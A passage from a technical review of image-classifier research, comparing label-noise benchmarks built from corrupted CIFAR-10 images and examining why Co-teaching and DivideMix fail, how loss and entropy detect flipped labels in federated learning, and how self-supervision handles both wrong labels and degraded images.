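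The classifiers also get some clear images wrong, so not every wrong label is due to the corruption. An option called clean-start keeps only the images that all four classifiers recognise before the corruption. With frost at severity 1, this cuts the noise rate from 10.1% to 2.8%, so at least 72% of the wrong labels in the standard version are on images that some classifier misread without any frost. With Gaussian noise at severity 3, the rate falls only from 49.2% to 44.7%. The mild settings therefore mostly test the classifiers' ordinary mistakes, and only the severe ones show how damage to images affects their labels.

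### Measuring instance dependence

To measure how much the errors depend on the individual image, Islam and colleagues define noise transition heterogeneity, or nth:

nth = (1/N) · Σ ‖p(i) − m(i)‖², summed over the N images i.

Here p(i) is the soft label of image i, m(i) is the average soft label of all images with the same true class as image i, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of squared differences over the classes.

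If every horse has the soft label "half horse, half deer", each horse matches the class average, so nth is zero. If instead half of the horses have the soft label "certainly horse" and the other half "certainly deer", the class average and the 50% noise rate are unchanged, but each horse differs from the average by 0.5 on two classes, so nth is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5.

All 45 CIFAR-10 settings have a positive nth, but that alone is a weak result because any classifier responds differently to different images. The trend is more informative. As severity increases, nth rises at first for many corruption types and then levels off or falls, because the classifiers give similar answers for most images under heavy damage. If they labelled every image a frog, 90% of the labels would be wrong but nth would be zero.

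### Weak labellers as a comparison

Islam and colleagues compare CILN with PL-IDN, a benchmark from *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (Gu, Masotto and colleagues, 2021). PL-IDN also uses networks as annotators, but they label clear images and make mistakes because they have had little training. Gu and colleagues trained ten networks on about half of the CIFAR-10 training images and had them label the other half. They raised the noise rate mainly by shortening the training. The networks trained for 80,000 update steps in the low-noise version, where about 11% of the labels are wrong, 17,000 in the medium version (about 19%) and 5,000 in the high-noise version (about 48%).

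At similar noise rates, the label noise in the two benchmarks depends on the image to a similar degree. At the high noise level, nth is 0.152 for PL-IDN, 0.140 for CILN with severe contrast loss and 0.171 for CILN with Gaussian noise. Small differences in nth between the benchmarks mean little, because PL-IDN has ten labellers per image and CILN has four, and an average over fewer labellers varies more from image to image.

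Islam and colleagues also report that CILN's labels are closer to human ones than PL-IDN's, but their comparison doesn't support this. They compare both with CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image, using total variation distance, which is 0 when two label distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. At the high level, the distance from the human labels is 0.742 for PL-IDN and 0.486 for CILN with contrast loss.

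However, all three PL-IDN distances are identical to those Gu and colleagues published in 2021, which they measured against an altered human reference. People mislabelled only about 4.8% of the images, so Gu and colleagues scaled up the human errors until the error rate matched that of each synthetic dataset. CILN's distances are all between 0.007 and 0.035 above the noise rate, as expected when the comparison is with nearly error-free labels. The two sets of distances therefore have different reference points, and CILN's mostly reflect how many labels are wrong. CIFAR-10H's human labels are also for clear images, so they can't show how people would label damaged ones.

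### Where Co-teaching and DivideMix break down

Islam and colleagues trained networks on both benchmarks with ordinary cross-entropy ("plain training"), with Co-teaching, which learns only from low-loss examples, and with DivideMix, which removes the labels of high-loss examples but keeps the images. On CILN they ran each method twice with the same labels, once on the clean images and once on the corrupted ones. All test images were clean. The table gives accuracy averaged over three runs, with results for clean training images before the slash and corrupted ones after it.

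| Training set | Noise rate | Plain training | Co-teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PL-IDN, low | 10.8% | 84.4% | 85.6% | 69.2% |
| CILN, frost, severity 1 | 10.1% | 85.0 / 84.6% | 86.8 / 85.9% | 71.9 / 69.0% |
| PL-IDN, medium | 19.4% | 79.1% | 82.3% | 68.8% |
| CILN, snow, severity 3 | 19.4% | 78.9 / 80.8% | 84.3 / 83.1% | 67.6 / 65.5% |
| PL-IDN, high | 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
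| CILN, contrast, severity 5 | 47.3% | 59.1 / 51.4% | 42.8 / 22.1% | 45.2 / 22.3% |
| CILN, Gaussian noise, severity 3 | 49.2% | 60.6 / 61.3% | 44.9 / 44.7% | 45.8 / 47.0% |
| CILN, shot noise, severity 5 | 54.5% | not run | 28.7 / 28.6% | not run |
| CILN, pixelation, severity 5 | 58.2% | 46.5 / 49.5% | 27.1 / 26.6% | 37.0 / 36.4% |
| CILN, frosted glass, severity 3 | 64.6% | 41.2 / 47.8% | 21.4 / 20.5% | 29.9 / 32.1% |

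The two benchmarks give similar results at low and medium noise but differ near 48% noise. At that level, Co-teaching is 2.5 points ahead of plain training on PL-IDN. With severe contrast loss, it is 16 points behind plain training on clean images and 29 points behind on corrupted ones.

Plain training on clean images loses only three to four points when CILN's contrast or Gaussian labels replace PL-IDN's. The contrast and Gaussian labels are therefore only slightly worse to learn from, so most of Co-teaching's collapse must come from how it selects examples. The last three rows are less informative because their noise rates are well above 48%, and any method would do worse at those rates.

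Co-teaching itself seems to have run properly, because the new results are within 2.4 points of the 85.9%, 81.6% and 63.4% that Gu and colleagues had scored with it on the three PL-IDN versions.

### Attractor classes

The wrong labels in the severe CILN settings cluster in one class, which Islam and colleagues call an attractor class. The attractor depends on both the damage and the dataset. In CIFAR-10, severe pixel noise often shifts labels towards "frog", and blur often shifts them towards "cat". In MNIST, impulse noise makes many digits look like an 8, because the specks close the gaps in a 5 or a 3, while rotation shifts labels towards 2. Changing brightness barely affects the class shares in CIFAR-10 but concentrates the MNIST labels.

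Under Gaussian noise at severity 3, the share of images labelled "frog" rises by 22 percentage points. Since a tenth of CIFAR-10 images show frogs, about 32% of the labels, or 7,200 of 22,500, are "frog". Only 24.1% of those images, about 1,740, show a frog. The other 5,460 or so are about half of all the wrongly labelled images in the set.

The next table makes the same comparison for the other high-noise settings. The last two columns describe images whose true class is not the attractor. They are calculated from the published figures, assuming all classes are the same size.

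| Training set | Attractor | Gain in label share | Attractor labels that are right | Other images with the right label | Other images with the attractor's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PL-IDN, high | Truck | 8 points | 38.8% | 50% | 12% |
| Contrast, severity 5 | Cat | 19 points | 26.2% | 50% | 24% |
| Gaussian noise, severity 3 | Frog | 22 points | 24.1% | 48% | 27% |
| Pixelation, severity 5 | Truck | 20 points | 27.3% | 37% | 24% |
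| Frosted glass, severity 3 | Frog | 30 points | 19.9% | 30% | 36% |

With frosted glass, an image of something other than a frog is more likely to be labelled "frog" than to be labelled correctly. This is past the tipping point, so no defence that relies only on these labels could be expected to do well. In the other settings, the correct label is still the most likely on average, though by a much smaller margin than in PL-IDN. For particular classes or kinds of image, it may not be the most likely.

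### Low loss without a correct label

An attractor class undermines small-loss selection early in training. Without learning anything about the images, a network can lower its loss by giving each class a probability equal to its label's frequency. Under Gaussian noise, it would give every image a probability of 0.32 for "frog" and about 0.076 for each other class. The loss would be 1.1 on any image labelled "frog" and 2.6 on any other image.

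Suppose Co-teaching selected its examples at that moment and kept 51%, to match the noise rate. It would keep every image labelled "frog" (32% of the set) and fill the remaining 19% at random from the other labels. Only 39% of the selected labels would be correct, compared with 51% in the full set, so the selection would be worse than none. The networks would then train on mostly "frog" labels and become more likely to predict "frog", which would favour the same images in the next selection. For PL-IDN's high-noise version, the same calculation gives 50% correct labels after selection and 52% before, so the attractor does little harm there.

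This is a worst case. Co-teaching discards few examples in the first epochs, and a real network learns about the images while it learns how common each label is. But unlike the paper's explanation, the argument doesn't depend on whether the training images are clean or corrupted.

### Testing the published explanation

Islam and colleagues attribute the failure to wrong labels that match the corrupted image. A grainy image of a bird can look like a frog, so a network easily fits the label "frog" with low loss, and Co-teaching treats the label as correct. They cite the attractor classes as evidence.

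This doesn't appear to be the whole cause, because Co-teaching does not recover when it trains on the clean images, where the bird looks like a bird and the label "frog" doesn't fit. With Gaussian noise it scores 44.9% on clean images and 44.7% on corrupted ones, and the two scores are also within a point of each other with shot noise, pixelation and frosted glass. In these four settings, whether the wrong label fits the training image makes almost no difference to the score.

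Contrast loss is the exception. Co-teaching falls by 21 points when trained on low-contrast images instead of clean ones, while plain training falls by 8. The published explanation may account for some of the extra 13 points. Severe contrast loss also leaves little more than a grey image, so a network trained on such images does worse on clear test images.

Concentrated labels are more likely to be the main cause. Contrast loss and PL-IDN's high-noise version have nearly the same noise rate and nth, yet Co-teaching scores 23 points lower on Contrast loss, even with clean images. The two sets differ most clearly in their attractors, with "cat" gaining 19 points and "truck" gaining 8.

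Ma and colleagues provide related evidence from undamaged medical images. In their skin-lesion test with 20% label noise, Co-teaching kept nearly every correctly labelled image of the largest class but discarded every correctly labelled image of two rare classes that had high losses. Its accuracy was zero on those two classes and 73.1% overall at the end of training, compared with 80.0% overall for plain training.

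They then took the tissue-image dataset, whose classes are about equal in size, and removed images until the largest class had 100 times as many as the smallest. At 50% noise, Co-teaching's lead over plain training shrank from 30 points to 16. Uneven classes weakened Co-teaching even without image corruption, though it still beat plain training. In CILN, the true classes are even, but the recorded labels are uneven and most labels in the overfull class are wrong, so the harm could well be greater.

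A third possibility lies between these explanations. Under noise, a bird photographed in vegetation may get the label "frog" more often than a bird against the sky. The green background is still visible in the clean photograph, so a network could learn to predict the wrong label from it. Testing Co-teaching on a synthetic copy of CILN's labels with the same class confusions, like the copy Wei and colleagues made of human labels, would separate this effect from concentration alone. If Co-teaching still failed, the link between the label and the individual image would not be needed to explain the failure.

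The class-by-class selection that Gui and colleagues recommend would be another test. Under Gaussian noise, a correct filter would remove 76% of the images labelled "frog" but only 37% of the others, so one discard rate for the whole batch can't suit both. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) addresses a similar problem in telescope detections, where wrong labels are much more common in the "bogus" class than in the "transient" class of real events. Its version of Co-teaching sets a separate discard rate for each class and selects low-loss examples within each.

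*XMix* modifies DivideMix in a comparable way. It separates the losses class by class and adds images that look similar to those already selected, searching more widely for the class with the fewest. Under 40% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, these and other changes raised DivideMix's accuracy from 91.7% to 94.6%. If class-by-class selection also restored accuracy on CILN, that would be strong evidence for the role of the attractors.

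### Doubts about the DivideMix runs

DivideMix scored 13 points below plain training with mild frost and 15 points below it on PL-IDN's low-noise version, even though most labels were correct in both cases. DivideMix usually does much better. *XMix*, for example, lists 96.1% for it on CIFAR-10 at a stated 20% symmetric noise.

The amount of data explains only part of the gap. Li and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on 50,000 images for 300 epochs, while each CILN setting has 22,500 images. But plain training on the same 22,500 images reached 85%, and a working DivideMix should at least come close to that when only a tenth of the labels are wrong. The set-up, such as the training length or the method's settings, is a more likely cause.

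DivideMix also adds a loss term that penalises the network when its average prediction over a batch strays from equal shares for all classes, which should help against attractors. Since CIFAR-10's true classes are equal in size, this term ought to counter a drift towards "frog". A properly tuned DivideMix might therefore do much better on CILN than the published scores suggest. Until someone repeats those runs, the evidence that small-loss selection fails on wrong labels caused by corruption comes mainly from Co-teaching.

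Islam and colleagues also left out plain training and DivideMix for shot noise because Gaussian noise already represented that group. They did not train DivideMix on any clean-start set, reasoning that Co-teaching had already confirmed the failure. Co-teaching's clean-start result with Gaussian noise supports them. It scored 46.4% on clean images, 12 points below plain training, even though all four classifiers had recognised every image before the corruption, so images that were confusing from the start can't be the reason. But for pixelation and frosted glass with clean-start, there is no plain-training score to compare with Co-teaching's 28.6% and 22.3%.

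### Networks as annotators

CILN's wrong labels all come from classifiers, and classifiers and people make different mistakes on damaged images. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) tested people and three networks on degraded photographs from 16 classes. Under strong pixel noise, two of the networks, AlexNet and GoogLeNet, classified almost every image as "bottle", while people still spread their answers over the classes. The classes that the networks chose most often usually differed between networks and between kinds of damage, and did not simply follow how common the classes were in the training data.

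In *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) compared the mistakes that people and networks made on images with 12 kinds of distortion. For each pair of classes, they compared how often one was mistaken for the other with how often the reverse happened. People's confusions were lopsided for 71% of the pairs and networks' for 54%, but the average imbalance in the lopsided pairs was more than three times as large for networks. The networks mislabelled many kinds of image as one of a few classes, while people had slight preferences spread over many classes. Fifteen newer models, including vision transformers, also had more lopsided confusions overall than people did.

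Human annotators who saw CILN's corrupted images would therefore probably spread their mistakes more evenly, and Co-teaching might work better on their labels. CILN more closely resembles a dataset in which software labels the degraded images automatically.

Islam and colleagues also acknowledge that a different pool of classifiers might produce different attractors. Geirhos and colleagues found in their 2018 experiments that networks trained on distorted images spread their answers over the classes largely as people do. Caglar and colleagues found that the overall imbalance in such networks' confusions is close to that in people's, but is spread over fewer pairs of classes. A pool trained with a corruption defence would also misclassify fewer of the damaged images, so the same Gaussian noise would produce fewer wrong labels and probably a weaker pull towards "frog".

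## Telling flipped labels from noisy images in a dataset

Wrong labels and degraded images need different repairs. Someone who finds a clear photograph of a horse labelled "deer" can correct the label and keep the picture, but a grainy photograph with the right label needs no relabelling. In September 2026, Scott and colleagues tested how well two common signals detect each fault.

They worked in federated learning, where several devices or organisations, called clients, train one shared model without pooling their data. In each round, every client trains the current model on its own examples, and a server averages the results to produce the next shared model. The server never receives the examples, so its operators can't inspect them for faults.

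### Loss and uncertainty

One signal is the loss on the recorded label, which small-loss selection also uses. The loss rises as the network gives that label less probability, and *Confident Learning* (2019) uses this probability to find label errors. The other signal is uncertainty, which depends on the image but not on its label.

Scott and colleagues measured both with repeated dropout passes. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network during training, and researchers normally disable it afterwards. If they leave it on, the prediction for the same image varies from pass to pass. Scott and colleagues ran 20 passes per image and computed the loss from the average prediction. Their main uncertainty measure, expected entropy, is the average over the passes of

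H(p) = −Σ p(k) log p(k), summed over the classes k.

H is 0 when one class has all the probability and about 2.3 when ten classes share it equally.

Suppose every pass gives a clear horse photograph probabilities of 0.90 for horse, 0.02 for deer and 0.01 for each other class, and gives a grainy one 0.40, 0.20 and 0.05.

| Example | Loss | Expected entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Clear horse labelled "horse" | 0.11 | 0.54 |
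| Clear horse labelled "deer" | 3.91 | 0.54 |
| Grainy horse labelled "horse" | 0.92 | 1.89 |

The wrong label raises only the loss, while the grain raises both.

Scott and colleagues also tested three other uncertainty measures. The first, mutual information, is the entropy of the average prediction minus the expected entropy, so it measures disagreement between passes. If half the passes give 0.9 for horse and 0.1 for deer and the rest give the reverse, the expected entropy is 0.33 and the mutual information is 0.37. If every pass gives 0.5 to each, the expected entropy is 0.69 and the mutual information is 0. The second measure is the variance of the probabilities between passes. The third is a variance estimate from a small extra part of the network, trained alongside the classifier.

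Researchers usually treat expected entropy as a measure of uncertainty in the data and mutual information as a measure of uncertainty in the model. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, describes data uncertainty as noise "mostly in labels", which might suggest that expected entropy is good at finding wrong labels.

### Scoring a detector

Scott and colleagues evaluated each signal by its detection AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half.

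Suppose two mislabelled images have losses of 3.9 and 0.8, and three correctly labelled ones have losses of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.2. These make six pairs of one mislabelled and one correctly labelled image, and the mislabelled image has the higher loss in every pair except 0.8 against 1.2. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83. A signal no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5. An AUC below 0.5 means the signal tends to rank clean examples as more suspicious than corrupted ones.

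### The experiment

The shared model, a small convolutional network called ResNet-20, trained for 50 rounds across ten clients. The training data was either CIFAR-10 or SVHN, which contains photographs of house-number digits in the same 32×32 format. Scott and colleagues corrupted 20%, 40% or 60% of the examples in each of two, four, six or eight clients.

In some runs, the researchers gave each corrupted example a random wrong label that stayed the same throughout. In others, they kept the correct label and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the image, drawing new noise each time. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this noise is stronger than four of the five Gaussian noise levels in ImageNet-C.

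Scott and colleagues tested 25 conditions, with 12 combinations for each fault and one clean control. They ran each condition at three levels of unevenness in how classes were spread across clients, with three random seeds per level. That made 225 runs per dataset and 450 in total.

The table gives the AUC for separating spoiled from clean examples within the same client, averaged over all these settings and the last ten rounds.

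| Signal | Flips, CIFAR-10 | Flips, SVHN | Noise, CIFAR-10 | Noise, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Expected entropy | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Mutual information | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Variance between passes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Learned variance | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.28 |

Loss detected flipped labels well, and no uncertainty measure did better than chance.

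### Why the network stays sure about a mislabelled image

A network computes its prediction from the image alone, so a wrong label can affect the prediction only through training. Even when 60% of a client's labels are wrong, random flips leave 40% of its horses labelled "horse" and only about 7% labelled as each of the other classes. "Horse" remains the most common label for horses, so the shared model can still recognise a clear horse.

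Label noise raises uncertainty for both correctly and wrongly labelled images. If 40% of all labels are wrong at random, the network that best fits the labels gives a clear horse a probability of 0.6 for "horse" and 0.044 for each other class. Its entropy is 1.55 for every clear horse, compared with 0 if all labels were correct. Its loss, however, is 0.51 for a horse labelled "horse" and 3.11 for one labelled "deer". High entropy can therefore be a sign that a dataset has many wrong labels, but it can't show which ones they are. In *Not Just How Much, But Where*, Toure and Stephens (2026) use entropy to measure noise across a whole dataset. They flipped 10% to 50% of the training labels and took the average expected entropy over a clean test set as the measure of added data uncertainty.

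The choice of examples to score may also have guaranteed the result. Scott and colleagues say they computed the signals on each client's "local validation split". If the clients did not train on those images, as the name suggests, the flipped labels on them never influenced the network. Because the flips were random, any score that ignores the label would then have an expected AUC of exactly 0.5. The reported AUCs of 0.49 and 0.50 would therefore be weak evidence about uncertainty on examples the network has trained on.

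A model's uncertainty on training examples can help identify wrong labels. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* tracked entropy while training on medical images and found that it fell steadily for correctly labelled images but stayed high for mislabelled ones. *Uncertainty Based Detection and Relabeling of Noisy Image Labels* (2019) reports that uncertainty estimated by combining dropout with several networks was very effective at finding wrong labels.

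However, difficult images with correct labels also kept a high entropy, and their curves were almost indistinguishable from those of mislabelled images. The medical-image method therefore also uses the recorded label, counting entropy as positive when the network's top prediction matches the label and negative when it doesn't, then adding up the values over all epochs. The values for a difficult but correctly labelled image often start negative and later turn positive, while those for a mislabelled image usually stay negative.

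### When loss becomes less reliable

The AUC of the loss fell as the number of wrong labels grew. With two corrupted clients and 20% of their labels flipped, it was 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on SVHN. With eight corrupted clients and 60% flipped, it was 0.70 on CIFAR-10 and 0.86 on SVHN. If the clients were equal in size, the share of wrong labels in the whole federation rose from 4% to 48%.

Scott and colleagues suggest that training raises the probability of the wrong labels, which shrinks the mismatch that loss measures. A simpler explanation is that the network became worse. Between the same two settings, its accuracy on clean test images fell from 66.8% to 31.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 92.4% to 59.5% on SVHN. A network that often fails to recognise horses gives a high loss to many correctly labelled horses. This would also explain why loss worked better on SVHN, the easier dataset. If the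 scored images were held out, the drop in accuracy is the likelier explanation, because the network couldn't have memorised their labels.

### Noisy images

Image noise makes the network's predictions less certain, which raises the entropy and usually lowers the probability of the correct label. Expected entropy detected the noise only slightly better than loss did, by 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on SVHN, though it was ahead in all three random seeds on both datasets. With two corrupted clients, loss was slightly ahead on CIFAR-10, and entropy led in every setting only when at least four clients were corrupted.

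Neither signal was good at finding noisy images. Entropy's AUC of 0.67 means a noisy image has higher entropy than a clean one only two times in three, because many clean images are also hard to classify. The learned variance did worse. Its AUC of 0.28 on SVHN means it usually rated noisy images as less uncertain than clean ones, and Scott and colleagues could not explain why.

Noisy images raised accuracy on clean test images by between 0.2 and 1.4 points in every setting. The noise was new on every pass, so it probably worked as data augmentation, much as it did when Rusak and colleagues deliberately trained on Gaussian noise. Flipped labels, at the worst setting, cut accuracy from 69.7% to 31.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 93.2% to 59.5% on SVHN. Uncertainty therefore detected the noisy images but missed the flipped labels that lowered accuracy.

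A score that depends on the label can stay stable or fall when an image is noisy, depending on how much of the object the noise hides. Yang and Weng (2025), in *Detecting Mislabeled and Corrupted Data via Pointwise Mutual Information*, scored each MNIST example by how strongly its image and label go together, compared with similar examples. Mislabelled digits consistently had negative scores. Strong Gaussian noise left the scores stable because the digits were still recognisable, but distortions that made a digit unreadable lowered its score sharply.

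*Data Valuation and Detections in Federated Learning* (2023) introduces FedBary, a method that measures how far each client's data lies from a trusted validation set. On CIFAR-10, it flagged all the noisy images and no clean ones, but it was relatively poor at finding wrong labels because the distance hardly changed with the share of flipped labels.

### Comparing clients and comparing examples

Many federated systems look for bad clients instead of bad examples. *Collaboratively Learning Federated Models from Noisy Decentralized Data* (2024), for instance, uses the size of clients' training gradients to identify those with noisy images. Scott and colleagues also ran a client-level version of their test, averaging each signal over a client's examples and ranking the ten clients.

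Expected entropy now seemed able to detect flipped labels, with an AUC of 0.63 on CIFAR-10 and 0.73 on SVHN. But a client's average entropy also depends on which classes it holds. A client with mostly cats and dogs, which networks often confuse, will have a higher average entropy than one with mostly ships and trucks, even if all its data are sound. The mix of classes can differ greatly between clients. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), which introduced federated averaging, included a test in which each client had only two of the ten digits.

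To measure this effect, Scott and colleagues took the clients they had corrupted in one run and ranked them in a matching run with no corruption. The AUCs should have been near 0.5 because there was nothing to detect, but on SVHN they lay anywhere between 0.45 and 0.66, and on CIFAR-10 the lowest was 0.36 and the highest 0.67. The AUC of 0.63 for flips on CIFAR-10 is within the CIFAR-10 range.

Comparing examples within one client removes this problem because the spoiled and clean images come from the same mix of classes and are scored by the same model. Entropy then no longer distinguishes flipped labels from correct ones. Flipped labels may still cause part of the difference in entropy between clients. If one client holds most of the horses and many of its labels are wrong, the shared model will learn horses poorly and be unsure about all of them. That would raise the client's average entropy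 without separating its wrong labels from its right ones.

Ranking clients by how often the model disagreed with their recorded labels worked well for finding flips, with AUCs of 0.96 and 0.99, and at least 0.91 however unevenly the classes were spread. Averaging over many images also made clients with noisy images easier to find than individual noisy images. Ranking clients by entropy gave AUCs of 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on SVHN, although on SVHN the AUC fell from 1.00 with the most even spread of classes to 0.72 with the least even.

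### Filtering data by one signal

If a client has 1,000 images, 400 of them mislabelled at random, and entropy is no better than chance at finding the wrong labels, discarding the 400 most uncertain images removes about 160 wrong labels and 240 correct ones. About 240 of the remaining 600 labels are still wrong, the same 40% as before, and the client has lost two fifths of its data.

A filter that discards high-loss examples would find most of the flipped labels but would also discard noisy images more often than clean ones. Tuor, Wang and colleagues (2020) built such a filter in *Overcoming Noisy and Irrelevant Data in Federated Learning*. A model trained on a small, trusted dataset computes the loss on each client's examples, and the client drops those above a threshold. They reason that irrelevant images will have a high loss because the model will be uncertain about them. But a clear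 image of a horse labelled "deer" also has a high loss, so a single threshold can't separate mislabelled images from irrelevant ones.

Loss and entropy together could separate flipped labels from noisy images. High loss with low entropy suggests a wrong label on a clear image, while high entropy suggests a degraded or difficult image whose label may be fine. Scott and colleagues recommend monitoring both but leave the design of a combined rule to later work. Their experiment doesn't show that such a rule would work. No client had both faults, so they measured only how well each signal separates spoiled examples from clean ones, not how well it separates flipped labels from noisy images.

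The same gap exists outside federated learning. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) tested 13 scores for finding problem examples on eight kinds of problem, including added image noise and three patterns of wrong labels. The scores' rankings changed with the kind of problem. Scores that track the network's outputs during training were the best general choice, while those based on distances between images worked better for changed images than for wrong labels. Seedat and colleagues warn that users cannot tell from these results which kind of problem a dataset has.

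Scott and colleagues' results also come from only one network, ten clients, one strength of Gaussian noise and random label flips. Blur or fog might affect entropy differently. The paper warns that flips towards a single class could change the result, which is consistent with the narrow gap in loss between correct and wrong labels under 45% pairflip noise. Adding entropy to the filter would not help with pairflip noise, because the network that best fits such labels has the same entropy, 0.69, on every clear image of a horse, whether or not its label is correct.

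## Methods tried on both problems

A training method that protects a network against both wrong labels and degraded images doesn't have to tell them apart, as a filter for training data does. Researchers have tried three ideas on both problems: adding a task that needs no labels, making the network less sensitive to changes in its weights, and giving suspicious examples less weight. An idea that helps with both may still work through two unrelated mechanisms, in which case success on one problem is weak evidence about the other.

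### Rotation prediction

*Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) adds a second task to ordinary classification. The researchers rotate each training picture by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and the network has to predict the angle. The task needs no annotator because the researchers already know how far they rotated each picture. Training on answers that come from the data itself is called self-supervised learning.

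The network has one output layer for the class and another for the angle, and both use the same internal features. The loss for a picture with recorded label y is

−log p(y) + 0.5 · R,

where R is the cross-entropy on the angle, averaged over the four rotated copies. A wrong label changes the first term and leaves R alone.

With correct labels, joint training on both tasks raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 72.3% to 76.9%, while accuracy on clean images rose only from 94.7% to 95.5%. Accuracy improved by 11.6 points on Gaussian noise, 11.4 on glass blur and 4.2 on frost, and fell slightly only on JPEG compression. The researchers argue that a network can recognise a zebra by its stripes but needs its shape to tell whether it is upside down, and that blur and pixel noise damage texture more than shape. The average gain is small compared with that of AugMix, which cut error by about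 15 points on the same type of network in Otstot and colleagues' experiments.

For label noise, the researchers instead trained the network on rotations alone for 100 epochs, then on both tasks, with the noisy labels, for 40 more. They repeated this at 11 noise strengths from 0 to 1, using the version of symmetric noise that can redraw the true class. The table gives the average test error over the 11 runs.

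| Defence against wrong labels | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, rotations | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.4% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 47.4% |
| Loss correction, 5% trusted labels | 14.6% | 10.5% | 48.3% | 43.2% |
| Loss correction, 10% trusted labels | 11.6% | 9.6% | 39.1% | 36.8% |

The averages include a noise strength of 1, where the labels are random and a network without trusted labels can do no better than 90% error on CIFAR-10. If that run is excluded, rotations lower the error without loss correction from about 21% to 15%. On CIFAR-100, rotations alone did slightly better than loss correction with 5% trusted labels, a method designed for wrong labels.

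Rotation pre-training raised error by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 on CIFAR-100 when the labels were clean. Longer fine-tuning could remove this gap, but with noisy labels it made the network overfit the wrong ones. So part of the gain under label noise may come from fine-tuning only briefly on the noisy labels, which helps as early stopping does, and not from the rotation task.

The two gains probably have different causes. On CIFAR-10-C all the labels were correct, so a task that ignores labels had no label errors to protect the network from, and the improvement must come from the features the network learned. Under label noise the test images were clean, and the gain more likely came from the network learning useful features before it was trained on any wrong labels. Running each recipe on the other problem would show how far the causes overlap, but the paper reports neither run.

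There is some evidence that the two recipes overlap in another setting. In *On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness*, Kucer, Oyen and Kenyon (2021) combined self-supervision with adversarial training, in which a network trains on images altered to make it fail. Self-supervised pre-training worked better than starting from random weights, but added nothing when the self-supervised task was also part of the main training. They also replaced rotations with a jigsaw task, in which the network works out how pieces of a picture were shuffled, and saw a similar gain, so the benefit probably doesn't depend on using rotations.

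In their CIFAR-10 experiments, adding the rotation loss without using it to generate the adversarial images raised accuracy against weak attacks but lowered it against strong ones, from 8.1% to 4.1% when the attack was four times as strong as in training. This was measured on adversarial images, so it may not carry over to fog and blur.

### Self-supervised learning from corrupted pictures

A later result seems to contradict the 2019 one. In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) corrupted every training image of CIFAR-10, giving each one a fixed pattern of damage. They compared supervised training with SimCLR, a self-supervised method that trains a network to represent two altered versions of the same picture alike and other pictures differently. After training, they froze SimCLR's features and fitted a linear classifier to them.

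Both methods got worse as severity rose, but SimCLR fell much faster. Supervised accuracy stayed fairly stable under fog and frost, while SimCLR's could halve, from about 80% to 40%. The experiments behind the two papers differ in almost every respect that matters here:

| | Rotations, CIFAR-10-C | Rotations, label noise | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | Clean | Clean | Corrupted |
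| Labels used to learn features | Correct, throughout | None for 100 epochs, then noisy | None |
| Test images | Corrupted | Clean | Corrupted |

The 2019 experiment added the rotation task to supervised training on clear photographs with correct labels. The 2025 experiment used features learned from corrupted photographs without labels, so it gives no evidence that adding a rotation task to supervised training would hurt.

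SimCLR is weak because it trains without labels, so only its alterations to the pictures determine which differences count as important. Suppose each foggy photograph has its own pattern of fog. Cropping and recolouring leave much of that pattern in both versions of a picture, so the network can match them by their fog. Labels would discourage this, because horses appear under many fog patterns and all have the label "horse".

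Van Assel and colleagues make the argument exact for linear models. The version of the theory that covers methods like SimCLR ranks each feature by

s/(s + a),

where s is how much the feature varies between pictures and a is how much extra variation the alterations add to it. The model keeps the features with the highest scores. A useful feature with s = 1 and a = 0.25 scores 0.80. A fog feature with s = 1 and a = 0.1 scores 0.91, so the model prefers the fog. If the alterations also include artificial fog with a variance of 0.25, the fog's a rises to 0.35 and its score drops to 0.74, below that of the useful feature.

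More data does not change this ranking. With enough examples, a supervised linear model learns to ignore the corruption whatever the alterations, but a self-supervised one needs alterations that vary the corruption sufficiently, even with unlimited examples.

Experiments with deep networks agree fairly well. Adding mild corruption of the matching type to SimCLR's alterations raised accuracy on severity-4 fog from 49.0% to 67.1%. It raised the accuracy of VICReg, a related method, on severity-5 fog from 43.5% to 70.9%. Extra corruption improved SimCLR in 54 of 80 combinations of corruption type and severity. It did not help with spatter or brightness, and strong spatter may destroy useful features along with irrelevant ones.

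Robustness to corruption also depends on the type of self-supervision. In a test on 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy fell by a quarter on average between severity 1 and 5 for MAE, which learns by restoring hidden parts of a picture. It fell by 10.5% for DINO and 12.4% for BYOL, which, like SimCLR, compare representations of altered versions of a picture. A method that learns by restoring a corrupted picture also has to reproduce the corruption. According to the theory, however, restoration is the better choice when the irrelevant variation is weak.

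Wrong labels cannot affect self-supervised learning while it trains without labels, but the model also loses the help that labels give in learning to ignore input corruption such as fog.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Ordinary training looks for weights w with a low loss L(w). Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights whose loss stays low even after the worst small change:

minimise over w the maximum of L(w + ε), for changes ε of length at most ρ.

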